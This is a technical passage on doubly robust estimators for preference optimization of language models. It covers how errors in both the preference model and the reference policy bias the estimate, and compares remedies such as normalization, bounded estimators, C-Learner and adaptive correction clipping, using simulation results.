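When training starts from π̂_ref, every importance ratio is exactly 1, so the ratios average 1 and the effective sample size is at its maximum. The correction is zero, so the doubly robust and direct estimates agree. Importance sampling gives exactly ½, which can differ from the other two estimates if π̂_ref is wrong. In the example with answers A and B, if π̂_ref gives A a probability of 0.4, the other two estimates are 0.46 with the wrong preference model. The other checks would pass at the start even if both models were terrible, so a developer has to repeat them as π moves away from π̂_ref.

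They are also less informative late in training, when a few ratios dominate. In an earlier example, a typical difference of 0.2 per token between π's log-probabilities and the reference policy's reduced the effective sample size from 100,000 to about 600. With a difference of 0.1 it would be about 28,000, and with 0.05 about 73,000. They are therefore most informative in between, after π has changed enough for errors to show but before noise hides them.

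At each checkpoint, the developer should recalculate the ratios, their average and effective sample size, the differences between the three estimates, and the plot of residuals against ratios. Some of the ratios should be for new responses from the current π, since the dataset may contain few like them. Grouping residuals by length or source model doesn't involve π, so it needs repeating only when the preference model or the labels change.

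Fresh human comparisons are too expensive to collect at every stage. They matter most after the developer has chosen a policy and before its release. If the developer chose the policy for its high estimate, that estimate is probably too high, and labels collected after the choice don't have this bias.

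## Can the estimator be changed so that two wrong models do less harm?

Changing the estimator can reduce the harm from two wrong models, at least where that harm would be greatest. The product bias enters through the correction, so most repairs limit how far the correction can move the estimate. These repairs add no information that the two models lack, so an estimate can stay within sensible limits and still be wrong.

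### Limiting the weights

The mildest repair divides the correction by the average weight. In the survey problem, the estimate becomes

(1/n) Σ m̂(xᵢ) + [ Σ (tᵢ/ê(xᵢ)) · (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)) ] / [ Σ tᵢ/ê(xᵢ) ].

For total preference, a developer would divide DRPO's correction by the average importance ratio. This makes the correction a weighted average of the residuals, so it can't exceed the largest one. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the true value was 0.56 and the direct estimate was 0.62. When π̂_ref gave A a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the ratios averaged 2.1 and the correction lowered the estimate to 0.43. Dividing the correction by 2.1 gives 0.53, which is closer to the true value than the direct estimate is.

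Normalizing helps less when one weight is enormous, because the correction is then close to that one person's residual. Robins and colleagues included this estimator when they reran Kang and Schafer's simulation in their *Comment*. With both models wrong and 1,000 people, normalizing reduced the RMSE from 84 to 14, but regression had an RMSE of 1.7.

Trimming goes further by raising very small propensities to a minimum or dropping the people who have them. Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, show that trimming, like clipping the importance ratios, reduces variance but destroys double robustness. They restore it by correcting for the bias that trimming causes. Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, instead lowers the minimum propensity as the data grow, slowly enough for ordinary confidence intervals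 to work but fast enough to keep the added bias small. DRPO clips importance ratios at fixed limits and doesn't correct for the resulting bias. However, Ma and colleagues' and Dorn's methods are designed for propensities that really are close to zero, not for a model that gets them wrong.

### Keeping the estimate within the possible range

Some doubly robust estimators can never produce an impossible value, and Robins and colleagues describe two ways to build them.

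One way is to adjust the propensity model until the respondents' weighted average prediction equals the average prediction for everyone. The doubly robust estimate then reduces to a weighted average of observed outcomes, which can't fall outside their range. The other way is to adjust the outcome model until the weighted residuals sum to zero, as weighted least squares does, so that the estimate is an average of predictions. Robins and colleagues also tried adding the estimated propensity to the regression as a covariate. Unlike the inverse propensity, which did badly in Kang and Schafer's simulation, the propensity never exceeds 1, so the regression doesn't have to extrapolate to huge values. The table gives the RMSE with 1,000 people and both models wrong, calculated from the mean squared errors in the *Comment*.

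| Method | Original simulation | Groups swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 1.70 | 5.16 |
| Standard doubly robust | 83.95 | 3.40 |
| Normalized doubly robust | 13.90 | 3.37 |
| Adjusted propensity model | 3.81 | 3.34 |
| Weighted least squares with propensity as covariate | 2.83 | 2.99 |

The last two methods avoid the severe failure in the original simulation and still beat regression after the swap. But neither matches regression in the original simulation, so using them for protection means accepting worse performance in that case.

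*Bounded, Efficient, and Doubly Robust Estimation with Inverse Weighting* (Tan, 2008) refines the first approach. It adjusts the weights so that they average 1 and the weighted average of the predictions equals their overall average. The estimate always lies between the smallest and largest observed outcomes, even if both models are wrong. If the propensity model is right, the estimate is at least as precise in large samples as simple weighting, normalized weighting or the standard doubly robust formula with the same predictions. The equations for the simplest version may have no solution or several, so Tan replaced them with two maximization problems that are easier to solve.

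For preference data, the same idea would mean adjusting the importance ratios until they average 1 and the reweighted predictions for recorded responses match those for new ones. The estimate would be the share of the total weight held by winning responses, which always lies between 0 and 1. But a developer who forces the ratios to meet these conditions can no longer use the same conditions to check π̂_ref, because even a very poor π̂_ref would pass. The estimate could also still be far off, such as 0.9 for a policy with a true total preference of 0.5.

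### Training the outcome model so that no correction is needed

Cai, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Learning for Causal Inference*, build the correction into training. Their method, C-Learner, looks for the outcome model with the smallest prediction error among those that satisfy

Σ (tᵢ/ê(xᵢ)) · (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)) = 0

on the data used for the final estimate. Since the correction is zero, that estimate is just the average prediction. Targeted maximum likelihood also makes the correction zero, but it does so by adding a multiple of 1/ê(x) to a finished model's predictions, which can change them drastically where ê is tiny. C-Learner can change the predictions in any way the model allows and picks the change that costs the least accuracy.

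To see why this helps, Cai and colleagues analyze a linear regression with known propensities. The standard formula adds the full correction to the regression estimate. In this setting, C-Learner adds a fraction of that correction, which depends on the data and shrinks toward zero when the weights become unstable. In experiments that included text data and fine-tuned language models, C-Learner beat the standard methods when propensities were close to 0 or 1, and otherwise did about as well.

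Their analysis doesn't cover estimated propensities or a misspecified outcome model, so it offers no guarantee when both models are wrong. A wrong ê still imposes the wrong condition on m̂. Preference optimization has a further difficulty. The counterpart of the condition is

Σ [ŵ(y₁) − ŵ(y₂)] · [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)] = 0,

and the ratios ŵ change whenever π does. A developer would therefore have to keep retraining the preference model during policy training, or use the method only to evaluate finished policies.

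### Adaptive correction clipping

Testa and colleagues designed their remedy specifically for two wrong models. It uses their three-part form of the doubly robust estimate, which is the regression estimate plus the weighted estimate minus C, a weighted average of the predictions for respondents. The lower limit for C is a slack δ below the smaller of the regression and weighted estimates, and the upper limit is δ above the larger. If C is outside these limits, the rule replaces it with the nearer limit.

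Clipping leaves the doubly robust estimate unchanged if it lies between the regression and weighted estimates, or within δ of either. Otherwise, clipping moves it to the nearest edge of that range. In the worst sample that Robins and colleagues found, the regression estimate was 205.78, the weighted estimate was over 1,000 and the doubly robust estimate was −2,213. With δ = 0, clipping would return 205.78.

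Testa and colleagues prove that the clipped estimator keeps the main advantages of the standard one:

- **Consistency.** If either model is correct, the clipped estimate converges to the truth. The correct model's simple estimate converges there too, so clipping can't keep the doubly robust estimate away from it.
- **Efficiency.** Suppose the two models' errors shrink fast enough for the standard estimator to be efficient. If δ shrinks more slowly than the smaller of the two errors, the chance that clipping changes anything goes to zero, and the clipped estimator is efficient too.
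- **Safety.** In every sample, however wrong the models are, the error is at most the larger of the two simple estimates' errors plus δ.

With δ = 0, the estimate always lies between the two simple ones, but the efficiency theorem no longer applies. Clipping can still change good estimates even in very large samples, so the errors don't follow a normal distribution. For this case, Testa and colleagues simulate the joint errors of the three parts, clip each simulated result and use the clipped results to form the confidence interval. They prove that this works when both models are correct, but not when both are wrong.

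### What the safety theorem guarantees

The theorem limits the damage to that of the worse simple method, which may itself be bad. The next table applies the rule with δ = 0 to the biases from the earlier two-group survey example.

| Estimated propensity in group B (true value 0.10) | Regression | Weighting | Standard doubly robust | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.5 | +1.00 | +4.00 | +1.00 |
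| 0.05 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| 0.08 | −0.5 | +0.06 | +0.25 | +0.06 |
| 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.80 | −0.50 |

Clipping reduces the bias in every row, but in the first and last rows it selects the worse of the two simple methods. In the first row, regression alone would have had half the bias. Clipping selects whichever simple estimate is closer to the doubly robust estimate, which is not necessarily the better one, so it selects the better method in the second and third rows only by chance.

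Testa and colleagues also show that clipping can make the estimate worse only if the truth and the doubly robust estimate lie beyond the same edge of the allowed interval. Even then, the clipped estimate is at least as accurate as the better simple estimate. If the truth lies inside the interval, or if the truth and the doubly robust estimate lie beyond opposite edges, clipping can only bring the estimate closer to the truth.

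Clipping would make the estimate worse in the preference example. When A had a probability of 0.4 under π̂_ref, the direct estimate was 0.62, the importance sampling estimate was 0.67 and the doubly robust estimate was 0.54. The truth is 0.56, but clipping with δ = 0 would raise the doubly robust estimate to 0.62. Both simple estimates were too high, so clipping would undo a correction that was mostly right.

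### How much slack?

Testa and colleagues suggest

δ = σ · log(n) / n^(1/4),

where σ is a scale factor estimated from the data. The natural choice for σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no preference. With 3,000 comparisons, δ is then 0.5 × 8.01 / 7.40, or about 0.54.

That is more than half of the probability scale. If the direct estimate is 0.5, the allowed interval includes every value from 0 to 1, so the rule could change only impossible estimates, those below 0 or above 1. In the IMDb test by Xu and colleagues, the typical error with two wrong models and 3,000 comparisons was 0.21, and the rule would not have changed most such estimates. The slack shrinks very slowly with more data, to 0.32 with 100,000 comparisons, 0.22 with a million, and 0.05 with about two billion.

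The simulations can't have used this value either. Testa and colleagues don't state their δ, but the outcome in Kang and Schafer's population has a standard deviation of about 36, which gives a δ of 44.5 for 1,000 people. Clipping with that much slack would affect only extremely wrong estimates and leave the median error unchanged, but clipping reduced the median error from 5.30 to 1.66. The clipped estimates were also only about 0.7 lower on average than those with no slack, which suggests a δ of around 1. The formula gives 1.2 if σ is 1, though that may be a coincidence.

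The efficiency theorem restricts only how fast δ shrinks. Changing the constant in the preference example from 0.5 to 0.05 would still satisfy the theorem and would reduce the slack to 0.054. At realistic sample sizes, this constant determines almost all of the protection, but the theory doesn't show how to choose it.

### How well did it work?

With both models wrong, Testa and colleagues found these errors in Kang and Schafer's simulation:

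| Method | RMSE, 200 people | RMSE, 1,000 people | Median error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 3.31 | 1.68 | 1.18 |
| Standard doubly robust | 21.93 | 77.57 | 5.30 |
| Clipped, with slack | 3.81 | 2.16 | 1.66 |
| Clipped, δ = 0 | 3.38 | 1.72 | 1.23 |

Clipping eliminated the extreme errors, and with no slack it nearly matched regression. But this simulation favors clipping, because the doubly robust estimate is usually too low and regression is usually the lower of the two simple estimates. Clipping therefore tends to return the regression estimate, which is the best one available.

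After Robins and colleagues swapped the groups, regression was 4.97 too high on average, normalized weighting 3.68 and the doubly robust estimator 3.07. These averages suggest that clipping the doubly robust estimate to the interval between the regression and normalized weighting estimates would have made it slightly worse. Testa and colleagues don't report results for the swapped version.

The formula for the rule uses simple weighting, but the errors Testa and colleagues report for weighting in their main results match those they give elsewhere for normalized weighting. Their simulations may therefore have used normalized weighting for the other end of the interval, which would make the interval much narrower.

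The clipped estimator's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of samples of 1,000 people, compared with 72% for the standard estimator. But they were no narrower than the standard estimator's and almost ten times as wide as regression's, so clipping centered the intervals better without making them more informative.

Testa and colleagues also compared levels of 270 peptides, which are fragments of proteins, in people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They found 55 significant differences with the standard estimator and 67 with the clipped one, including 54 of the original 55. Earlier research had linked the genes behind the 13 additional peptides to the disease, which is mildly encouraging. But they did not adjust for multiple tests, and 270 tests at the 5% level would produce about 13 false positives even if the disease had no effect.

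### From one estimate to the training of a policy

Nobody appears to have tried adaptive correction clipping in preference optimization. Doubly robust training of language models is rare. Before DRPO, *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) proposed it for data in which each text has its own numerical outcome, rather than for pairwise comparisons.

The rule should transfer most easily to evaluating a few finished policies. A developer can compute the direct, importance-sampling and doubly robust estimates for each policy on the whole dataset, then clip the doubly robust estimate. The rule is harder to use in training, because each update uses a small batch of records, and an importance-sampling estimate from so few would be too noisy to set a useful limit.

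Clipping also changes what training maximizes. Whenever the doubly robust estimate is above the allowed interval, the clipped estimate equals δ plus the higher of the two simple estimates. Training would then push up whichever simple estimate is higher, and simple importance sampling can overestimate by any amount.

The earlier example with three possible responses shows how this can make the rule fail. A was the best response, but B had the higher doubly robust estimate, 0.62 against 0.60, because π̂_ref gave B a fifth of its true probability. The direct estimate for B was 0.47. Simple importance sampling multiplies B's true win rate of 0.50 by five, which gives 2.5. Since 0.62 lies between 0.47 and 2.5, clipping does not change it even with δ = 0, and training still chooses B.

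Normalized importance sampling gives 0.50 for B. Clipping then lowers B's estimate from 0.62 to 0.50, and A wins. The error cancels completely here because every record with B has the same wrong ratio. In a real dataset, the ratios would be wrong by different amounts for different responses, so the error would cancel only partly. Still, a developer who wants to try clipping should normalize the ratios first.

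The safety theorem also becomes weaker when training compares many policies. As with DRPO, choosing the policy with the highest estimate can lose up to twice the largest error on any policy. For clipped estimates, that error can be as large as the largest error either simple method makes on any policy, plus the slack δ. With the suggested δ of 0.54, 2δ is already 1.08, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the chosen policy.

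### Simpler alternatives

Logging the true probabilities of new responses removes the product bias instead of limiting it, as long as nothing clips the ratios. Robins and colleagues' simulations illustrate the benefit. With 1,000 people, a correct propensity model and a wrong outcome model, their doubly robust estimators had RMSEs of 1.26 to 1.68 in the original version and 1.32 to 1.73 after the swap. Regression's RMSEs were 1.70 in the original and 5.16 after the swap. When both models were wrong, none of the methods did as well in both versions.

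Logging doesn't remove the need for bounds. Robins and colleagues point out that even with known propensities, no unbiased estimator of the average of a yes-or-no outcome is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1. When the weights vary greatly, they prefer a bounded estimator with a little bias, and the same advice makes sense for importance ratios. Neither logging nor a method that relies on a known reference policy, such as VRPO, helps with an existing dataset whose original model is unavailable.

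Collecting new comparisons during training helps with the errors in both models. After each round, the current policy writes new responses, people compare them, and that policy becomes the reference for the next round. The preference model is then trained on responses that π now writes, and the importance ratios start again from 1. In the earlier calculation, 100,000 comparisons were worth only about 600 once π's log-probabilities had moved by 0.2 per token. If the developer instead collects 25,000 comparisons in each of four rounds, and the policy moves by 0.05 per token in each, every round's data keep about 73% of their value. The total number of labels is the same, but training has to wait for people to supply them, and each round measures preference over the previous round's policy instead of the original one.

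If neither is possible, a developer can drop the correction and use the direct method alone. Its estimate stays between 0 and 1, and its bias can't exceed the preference model's largest error. The main danger is that the preference model can extrapolate without any visible sign, as Tan warns in his *Comment* on Kang and Schafer. Training makes this worse because it favors responses that the model overrates.

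Tan's comparison of the two approaches also suggests when to accept that risk. He shows that adding an outcome model to a weighting method can reduce both bias and variance. Adding weights to an outcome model can reduce bias, but if the outcome model is already right and well fitted, the weights can't reduce variance in large samples and may increase it. A developer with logged probabilities therefore has little reason not to add a preference model. A developer with a strong preference model but only a rough reconstruction of the reference policy has much less to gain from adding weights, and may do better to collect new comparisons.
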